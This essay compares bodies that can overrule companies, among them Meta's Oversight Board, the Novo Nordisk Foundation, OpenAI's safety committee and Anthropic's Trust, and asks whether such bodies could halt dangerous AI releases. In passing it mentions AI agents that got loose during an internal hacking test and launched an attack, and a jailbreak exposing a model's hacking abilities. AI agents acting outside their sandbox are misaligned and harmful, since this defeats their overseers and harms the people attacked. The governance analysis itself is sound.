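Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board, a body outside its own management that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Users can appeal to the board after Meta removes their post or refuses to remove someone else's, and Meta can refer cases itself. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law.

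The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, but these are generally not binding. Meta must respond to the recommendations within 60 days, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, but it can decline them.

Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a separate trust. It contributed $130 million when it set up the trust in 2019 and pledged another $150 million in 2022. The board said then that these contributions are irrevocable and that the trust can spend them only on funding, managing and overseeing the board. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, which brings the total to at least $370 million.

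In May 2026 Meta promised the Oversight Board enough money to keep running through 2028. Meta did not announce the amount (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*), but MediaPost, citing Reuters, puts it at $13 million. If the 2024 pledge runs through 2027 and the new money is for 2028, the board's income from Meta would fall by more than half that year.

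The trust therefore protects the board's current budget better than its future funding. Meta cannot take money back to punish an unwelcome ruling, but it can decline to provide more when the money runs out, so a board that wants to exist in five years has some reason to avoid displeasing Meta. Even so, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has no publicly known reserved budget, and $30 million a year would pay for a capable technical staff.

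### What Meta obeys and what it keeps

The board's best-known case began in January 2021, when Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol and asked the board to review the decision. In May the board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook could not leave its length open. The ruling was binding, though it let Facebook choose the new penalty. Facebook complied by setting the suspension at two years.

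A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the board's binding orders and its recommendations more clearly. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, as it had to, but declined to suspend the accounts. A suspension would have mattered far more to Hun Sen, and probably to Meta's relations with his government.

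Meta's Oversight Board issued more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and MediaPost reports that the company implemented about 75% of them. That is a high rate for advice that Meta is free to ignore, and it suggests that the duty to reply publicly has some effect. But the percentage counts every recommendation equally, so a company could accept three small improvements to its user notices, reject one change that would cost it money, and still reach 75%.

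Meta also influences which large questions reach the board. Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) reports that Meta asked the board in 2022 for guidance on posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, then withdrew the request in May, which the board called "disappointing". The board could still rule on individual posts about the war, but it could not make Meta wait for its advice on the policy.

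In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, including speech about immigration and gender. These changes affected far more posts than its Oversight Board could review. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing them hastily and outside its normal procedure, and called on the company to assess their effects on human rights, but it had no power to reverse them.

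The Oversight Board survived, and Meta continued to fund it. The board's co-chair wrote in 2026 that Meta had renewed its promises to refer difficult cases, consult the board on broad policy questions and respond publicly to its recommendations (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). Meta can make these promises at little risk because the board's binding power covers only individual posts.

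Meta's compliance with rulings on individual posts is weak evidence that a developer would obey an order to halt its most important product. Both kinds of decision concern a single item and leave the general rules alone, but the consequences of a model release are much more like those of Meta's January 2025 change. A release reaches a huge number of people at once, and the company may have planned its revenue around it.

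The timing also differs, because the board usually rules after a post has been online for some time, and Meta can still remove the post or put it back. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot undo the harm that people have already done with it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it also cannot recall the copies that others have made. A body that worked at the Oversight Board's pace would be too slow to control releases unless each model had to wait for its decision. The Oversight Board has no say over Meta's own AI models, so Meta's response to such a wait is untested.

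Meta's Oversight Board publishes its decisions and reasons, and Meta publishes its replies, so anyone can see that the company removed Hun Sen's video but left his accounts up. OpenAI's committee and executives could easily do the same for the models the committee has delayed.

### How Novo Nordisk's owner replaced the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation's purposes are to provide a stable basis for the companies it controls and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes. It owns a little over a quarter of Novo Nordisk's capital through an investment company, Novo Holdings, but has about three-quarters of the votes. Other investors can therefore own most of the company's capital but cannot outvote the foundation.

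Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by the autumn of 2025, and in August the company had appointed a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, to revive sales of Wegovy. The foundation and the company's board agreed that the board needed new members but disagreed on how many. According to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*, the board proposed adding a few people with particular skills while keeping some continuity, whereas the foundation wanted a much more extensive change. *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* (Hipwell and Parker, 2025) describes the dispute as one over speed.

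On 21 October the chair, Helge Lund, announced that it had "not been possible to reach a common understanding". Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors would not stand for election at a special shareholders' meeting (Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up*). They could legally have stood and made their case to the shareholders, but they would have lost because the foundation had a majority of the votes.

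On 14 November, shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair and Cees de Jong as vice chair, along with other new directors (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Sørensen was a former chief executive of the company and already led the foundation. Five directors kept their seats: four elected by employees, and Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings.

The change took 24 days from the announcement. That is about as fast as anyone could expect, because the foundation had the votes, knew the company well and had a willing chair. But one candidate, Mikael Dolsten, dropped out before the meeting, and the foundation chose not to replace him immediately. It left the incoming board to find two more candidates for the annual meeting in March 2026, in addition to one already nominated (Novo Nordisk).

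Even a foundation that moved as fast as Novo's, starting on the day of OpenAI's first public warning about Astra, would have replaced the directors only three days before the launch. The new directors would have had little time to understand the model and vote on it. Anthropic's trustees would not need a shareholders' meeting, but the search for suitable directors could delay them too, as it delayed the Novo foundation.

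### Why the decision held

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board also used a clear legal power, and had to give way within five days. The Novo foundation met no comparable revolt, probably in part because it replaced directors, whom most employees rarely meet, and left the new chief executive in place. Staff had no popular leader to rally behind and no company offering to hire them all, as Microsoft had offered OpenAI's staff.

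Much of Novo Nordisk's value lies in patents, factories and approved drugs, which stay with the company when people resign. An AI developer has valuable models and contracts too, but it depends more on a small number of researchers whom competitors would hire at once. A foundation with the same voting power at an AI company would therefore have less leverage in a dispute with those researchers.

The foundation also offered a clear plan. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Novo Nordisk Board Shakeup After Governance Dispute with Foundation* reports that the foundation wanted to speed up structural change and restore the company's momentum. Employees and investors knew the new board's purpose and who would lead it, even if they doubted it would succeed, whereas OpenAI's directors had explained much less to their staff.

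The largest difference is that the Novo dispute was commercial. The foundation wanted Novo Nordisk to recover lost ground faster, and so did other shareholders, even if some would have preferred to keep Lund. Halting a release would cost an AI company revenue, so investors, business partners and staff who own shares would have reasons to resist that their counterparts at Novo Nordisk did not have. The case is good evidence that an owner with a charitable purpose can impose its will on a large company. But the foundation depends on Novo Nordisk's success to fund its grants, so the case does not show that such an owner would do so at a cost to itself.

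### Evidence from other Danish companies

Foundations control many Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and, indirectly, the shipping group Maersk. The founder typically gives a controlling stake to a foundation that has no owners, so investors cannot buy the foundation or vote to dissolve it. Danish authorities supervise these foundations and generally must approve changes to their basic terms.

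A standard argument in economics is that such companies will do badly because the foundation's board members don't get richer when the company does well, so they have no strong reason to cut waste or dismiss a poor manager. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has spent much of his career testing this prediction.

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange did at least as well as the exchange's other companies on several financial measures, including risk-adjusted stock returns. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned Danish companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than companies with other kinds of ownership.

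These results count against one worry about insulated bodies, that a company will decline if shareholders cannot discipline it, but they do not prove that foundation ownership is the cause. Founders may be more likely to set up a foundation when their company is already strong and stable, and such a company would tend to survive under any owner. A low rate of dismissing managers can reflect either patience or a board that is too comfortable to act.

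*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) avoids part of this problem by comparing foundation-owned companies with one another. Hansmann and Thomsen studied more than 100 Danish companies and measured "managerial distance", which is greater when the foundation's board is more separate from the company's management and board. Companies with more distance tended to perform better. They think this is because a separate foundation board behaves more like an outside owner, judging managers by their results instead of sharing responsibility for their decisions.

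That finding is directly relevant to OpenAI, whose foundation and company boards largely overlap. Anthropic's trustees don't sit on the company's board, so they have more distance from it but less information. Novo Nordisk moved closer to OpenAI's arrangement in 2025, when its foundation's leader, Sørensen, also became the company's chair. He could use his knowledge of the company to push the changes through quickly, but the foundation will find it harder to judge him as an outsider would.

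The Danish studies measured profits, debt and survival. They did not measure how often a foundation made its company give up a profitable product because it might harm other people, which is what halting an AI model would require. AI companies also need more outside money. A brewer can grow slowly out of its own profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had to raise tens of billions of dollars to pay for computing power. Special voting shares protect control at Anthropic much as they do at Novo Nordisk, but Anthropic still has to persuade investors to buy its ordinary shares.

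## The cases compared, and the arguments over insulated bodies

Of the six bodies below, only OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) both has an explicit power to halt an AI model and sits outside the company's management. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum is an internal body that approves releases. The other four have powers over whole companies, boards of directors or social media posts.

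| Body | Power over a release | Hears of a danger in time? | Independence | Does a refusal stick? | Who checks the body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Full control of the company | No; learned of ChatGPT from Twitter | Three of six members worked at OpenAI | No; the board gave way within five days | Delaware's attorney general |
| OpenAI's SSC | Can halt a release | Managers brief it on major releases; unknown for internal tests | No executives; most members have also sat on the company's board | Yes, in two delays that its chair described under oath | The foundation's board and two attorneys general |
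| Anthropic's Trust | Elects four of seven directors | Regular briefings, but no guaranteed notice of a launch | No shares; one trustee left for a job at Anthropic | Untested | The company and some long-term shareholders |
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Approves releases | Presumably, since releases need its approval | None; part of the company | Unknown | Google's management |
| Meta's Oversight Board | None over AI models; binding rulings on single posts | Usually rules after publication | Outside Meta, which funds it through a trust | Yes, on single posts | Meta, when it renews the funding |
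| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Controls the election of most directors | Well informed; its leader chairs the company | No outside owners, but needs the company's profits | Yes; seven directors left | Danish authorities |

The Novo Nordisk Foundation needed 24 days to replace the company's directors, whereas a committee with a veto can act the same day. Anthropic's trustees can only appoint directors, and appointing a majority may not always have given them control of the board. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, found a clause in the charter then in force under which some decisions could require the votes of 61% of directors, or the consent of a director chosen by investors. The Trust's four of seven seats amount to 57%. A separate agreement, unpublished at the time, listed those decisions. Holding back a model may never have been among them, and the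 clause may not have survived the share offering, but it is worth checking the agreements Anthropic has since filed.

Companies have tended to obey narrow orders and resist broad ones. OpenAI apparently accepted delays to two models but not the removal of its chief executive, and Meta takes down individual posts when ordered to but sets its own policies. That may be because narrow orders leave everyone's job and shares intact, or because the narrow orders so far have cost the companies little. No publicly known order from any of these bodies has cost a company as much as a six-month halt to its best model would.

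Outsiders can now read Anthropic's Trust agreement but not the contract that gives the SSC its approval right. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law makes it publish so little. Published terms can also go out of date quickly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 75% for having oversight bodies beyond its board, partly because executives had to share a decision to deploy with the Trust "before moving forward". Anthropic dropped that rule two months later.

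*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test for any company that says someone can stop its AI systems. The company should name the person who decides, date the arrangement, give a number that others can measure, and point to an occasion when someone used the power or tested it under independent observation. By that test, OpenAI has a named chair and a count of two delays but no dates. Anthropic's trustees and directors are named, but there is no reported stop.

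Two attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's arrangement, whereas Anthropic's trust agreement has no public enforcer. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that shareholders might sue trustees who hurt the company, but presumably not trustees who let it make money unsafely. Attorneys general have no financial stake in the company, though Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the will, the means or the political influence to police OpenAI well. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack suggests that its attorney general has the will, at least after harm has occurred.

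### How commercial pressure wears a mission down

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, argued that companies can lose their social commitments even when many shareholders would rather keep them. They called this "amoral drift".

Suppose a company gives up some profit to avoid harming other people, and a bidder offers shareholders an extra $5 a share to buy it and end the restraint. Suppose also that ending the restraint would cause $1 billion of harm. A shareholder with one share who minds harm to others as much as his own losses would refuse the $5 if his decision settled the outcome. But in a company with millions of shareholders, the chance of that might be one in a billion, so refusing would cost him $5 and prevent an expected $1 of harm. He therefore sells, the other shareholders sell for the same reason, and the bidder wins.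 Directors who expect this end the restraint themselves to keep control. Many directors also believe the law requires them to put shareholders' returns first, so they may end it even without a bidder.

The conclusion depends on how shareholders think about responsibility. According to ProMarket, Hart and Zingales expect drift if people judge an action only by its consequences. Someone who follows Kant's rule of acting only as he could want everyone to act has a reason to refuse the $5, however little his own share matters.

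Hart and Zingales list several defences, including charter provisions that protect the mission, shares with unequal votes, and boards modelled on those of charitable foundations. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic use all three. No bidder could now take control of OpenAI without the foundation's consent, or of Anthropic without the consent of its founders and the Trust.

They also made a very different recommendation, that companies ask shareholders to vote on policy. As Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* explains, shareholders who care only about profit would vote down a costly social goal, while those who care about the goal could support it. A vote could settle a general policy, such as whether to sell to the military. But it would be too slow for a release due in ten days, and the company could hardly send every shareholder the details of a model's hacking abilities.

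The two companies' actions only partly fit the theory. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. It had not yet sold any shares to the public, so the threat of a takeover cannot explain the decision. Competition can explain it, and competition is also a commercial pressure. But both companies have also held back models they could have sold, Mythos Preview at Anthropic and GPT-6.1 Astra at OpenAI.

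According to an abstract on LexBlog, such restraint comes from leaders rather than structures. In February 2026 Anthropic clashed with the US Department of Defense over limits on the military use of its models. Anthropic resisted the government's demands at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, which had the more elaborate structure, did not visibly resist. A comparison of two companies is weak evidence, especially since the leaders who took the risk at Anthropic had also designed its structure. Nor does a case in which the chief executive was determined to resist test an insulated body, which exists to stop a chief executive who wants to go ahead and should not.

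### Staff and suppliers with a stake

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders when they needed protection from researchers and cloud providers. Both groups can stop the companies' work, which shareholders cannot do by selling their shares. AI companies have also given both groups equity, because start-ups have little else to offer. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders".

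Equity changes what employees want from their employer. People on salary alone may lose their jobs if a risky plan fails and gain little if it works, so they have reason to prefer caution. People with shares gain a great deal from success, and OpenAI's valuation had almost tripled in about a year by the time its staff sold their shares to Thrive Capital. Microsoft had a different kind of power over OpenAI because it supplied the company's servers. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to them.

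The legal scholar Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies within weeks of OpenAI's crisis. He concluded that even creative corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks", as Board Agenda quotes him. He also thought a board that cared about safety would be too late to "pull the plug" once an AI system was out of control.

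Staff do not always push for speed, however. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, who had resigned when the board dismissed Altman. Their statement is weak evidence of what they would do in a dispute over a release, because they gave up nothing by signing it and did not ask their own employers to hold back a model.

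Suppliers can also push for restraint. In June 2026 Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power, warned US officials about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that could expose the hacking abilities of the newly launched Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos and imposed export controls that led the company to take both offline entirely. Amazon had no general vote at Anthropic, but its warning did more to stop a model than anything the trustees have done in public.

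The Harvard chapter considers two ways to change what superstakeholders want. One is to pay staff in shares whose number depends on the company's safety record over, say, three years. The chapter suggests having an outside referee like Anthropic's Trust measure that record, which would give the trustees some influence over staff pay. But a harm that takes ten years to appear would come too late to affect anyone's shares, and few recruits would wait ten years to be paid.

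Alternatively, a company could borrow money on unusual terms and pay its staff and suppliers in cash. It might issue bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or low-interest debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Either would make it expensive for existing shareholders if the company drifted from its mission. Lenders who would accept such terms would be hard to find, especially for the tens of billions of dollars a leading AI company needs.

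### Boards that do too much

Fried and Reiter worry that insulated bodies may hurt investors and defeat their own mission at the same time, whereas most critics fear that these bodies will give in to commercial pressure. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. To close the deal, Unilever accepted a board on which most directors chose their own successors and could not be removed at will by Unilever. These directors looked after the social mission and the brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the business.

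The two sides avoided open conflict for about 20 years. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the territories Israel occupies and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Lawsuits and boycotts followed, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything he needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors had wanted.

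Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors tried to remove Altman, but he stayed, while Murati and Sutskever, reportedly among the more safety-minded leaders, left to found competitors. Two cases are a small sample, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. OpenAI is also the weaker example, since WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Still, both boards took one drastic public step against opponents who could undo it. The SSC could also go too far. Because safety questions arise in many AI projects, as Fried and Reiter note, a determined committee could intervene in much of OpenAI's business.

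The safeguard Fried and Reiter prefer is the shareholder override in the Trust's original design. They call it a "kill switch" and think it makes a crisis at Anthropic much less likely. They wrote in May 2026, before Anthropic changed its charter and gave its founders voting control, so the trustees may be freer from investors and more exposed to the founders than they assumed.

### Part-time outsiders and frontier models

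Part-time directors and trustees may be unable to judge a frontier model, though they do not need to run the tests themselves. Directors approve mergers without valuing every factory, and a director with no technical training can still ask what test result would have changed the executives' minds. But someone has to check the executives' answer, and most of the people able to check it work for the executives.

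NASA faces a similar problem with software whose failure could kill astronauts. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks the software, because one kind of independence is not enough. Kolter and Christiano bring technical knowledge to the SSC, but it has no publicly known team of this kind.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) sets a higher standard for a single project to build very advanced AI. The project's board would consist of technical experts with the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors. This access would make them far less dependent on briefings. But the field is small, and many of the people who know enough to serve have worked for the companies, as Christiano did, or hope to.

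Time may be even scarcer than expertise. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They warn of "review debt", which grows when a company starts on the next model before anyone has resolved the doubts about the last one. Even with full access and plenty of expertise, OpenAI took about two months to understand the first signs of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack.

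### Unelected guardians

Fried and Reiter call the members of these bodies "agents without principals" because they answer to nobody but themselves. The public has a large stake in which AI models are released, and no say in who sits on the SSC or the Trust. However, the public also does not choose the chief executives who would otherwise decide. A committee that can only block a release also has less power than an executive who can order one, though blocking a release can still hurt people.

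Governments have a better claim to decide for the public, but the June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos did not reflect well on them. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, objected that companies used the same models to find flaws in their own code. He told Fortune, "There's nothing open and public about how we are determining this."

US officials who had a legal tool ready gave Anthropic 90 minutes, which is faster than its trustees could hope to act. This weakens a common defense of private oversight, that politics is too slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. What the officials lacked was a fair and open procedure. Just Security argues that the Trump administration had not seriously considered common-sense rules for the most powerful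 AI systems, and so came to depend on a company with which it was openly at odds.

Until such rules exist, an insulated body can make itself more legitimate by publishing the reasons for its decisions. Meta's Oversight Board does this, but the SSC does not.

### Restraint when rivals carry on

If one company holds back a model, a rival may take its customers and release something just as dangerous. Fried and Reiter therefore expect little benefit from guardians at only one or two companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies a game theory problem in which each player loses by holding back alone, although all would gain if everyone held back. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the industry must slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis broadly agreed.

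The strength of the competition argument depends on the danger. If a model could help criminals break into hospitals, fixing its safeguards before release prevents some break-ins even if rivals don't delay, unless the criminals can easily switch to an equally capable model. If the danger is a race to build AI that improves itself, a delay at one company may only change who gets there first. The argument is fairly weak against a four-week delay like Astra's. It is much stronger against the pause in research that Christiano wants, though he was calling on developers in general to stop.

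Restraint could also make it harder to raise money. Before Anthropic's share offering, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because the company is a public benefit corporation. Any such discount did not prevent Anthropic from raising more than $100 billion.

Companies help create the competition they cite as a reason not to stop. According to the personal newsletter vizierprime, Anthropic makes its restraint depend on what other developers do while its lobbying helps shape what they do. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, makes a more concrete charge, that OpenAI tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A rule for every developer is the obvious way out of a prisoner's dilemma, so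 a company that opposes such rules has a poor excuse for refusing to hold back alone.

The companies cannot easily solve the problem among themselves either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that rivals who share safety information directly may break antitrust law, and concludes that they need a government or private body as an intermediary.

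### What each repair would fix

Dedicated technical staff would help the SSC most, because it can already stop a release but relies on the company's employees to tell it when it should. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask who can fire those staff and who pays their pensions. They want all the developers to pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company pays its own examiners. The OpenAI Foundation could hire engineers much sooner than such a fund could be set up, and those engineers would at least not report to the executives whose work they were checking.

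The SSC and the Trust also need clearer authority over training and internal use, since the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give an outside supervisor the power to stop training runs above a set size, the release of models above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment. Those powers might still not have covered the attack, because nobody at OpenAI decided to let the agents out. A rule requiring independent approval for any hacking test without the usual safeguards and monitors would have come closer to covering it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* also proposes that staff be required to present a safety case to the board before they resume training after a halt.

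If a release required the body's approval, instead of going ahead unless the body objected, executives would have a reason to bring it the evidence early. But an absent or divided body would then block harmless models too, and Anthropic's Trust has often had two of its five seats empty. It would make sense to require approval only for models over a danger threshold. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes letting a simple majority of the board take reversible, lower-risk decisions but requiring a larger majority for decisions that may be irreversible. Publishing a model's weights would clearly require the larger majority.

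Publishing a record of decisions would be the least burdensome option. Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' plan, staff would write down before each important decision who supplied the evidence, who objected and who was making the decision. A supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would read a summary that left out the objectors' names. A company could start without waiting for others, because competitors would learn about its governance but little about its models. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after someone objected is more revealing than the number of halted releases, which is a poor measure because a careful company might rarely need to halt one.

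Protected reporting lines might have mattered most in 2026. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the factory without being punished. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* similarly proposes letting any employee who fears an imminent and extreme risk trigger a first halt. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, which would limit the disruption from false alarms. The OpenAI team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May could have benefited from a direct line to the SSC. Anthropic's trustees need one even more, because they have no staff of their own inside the company.

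None of these repairs would bind a company's rivals, and executives could abandon most of them under pressure unless someone outside could enforce them. Rosenbacke and colleagues take bank supervisors as their model. A supervisor starts with questions and warnings, which banks take seriously because orders can follow. AI companies could start with a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop them, much as New York's banks once let their own clearing house inspect them and expel those that failed, before legal supervision replaced that arrangement. Legal powers are no guarantee either. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.
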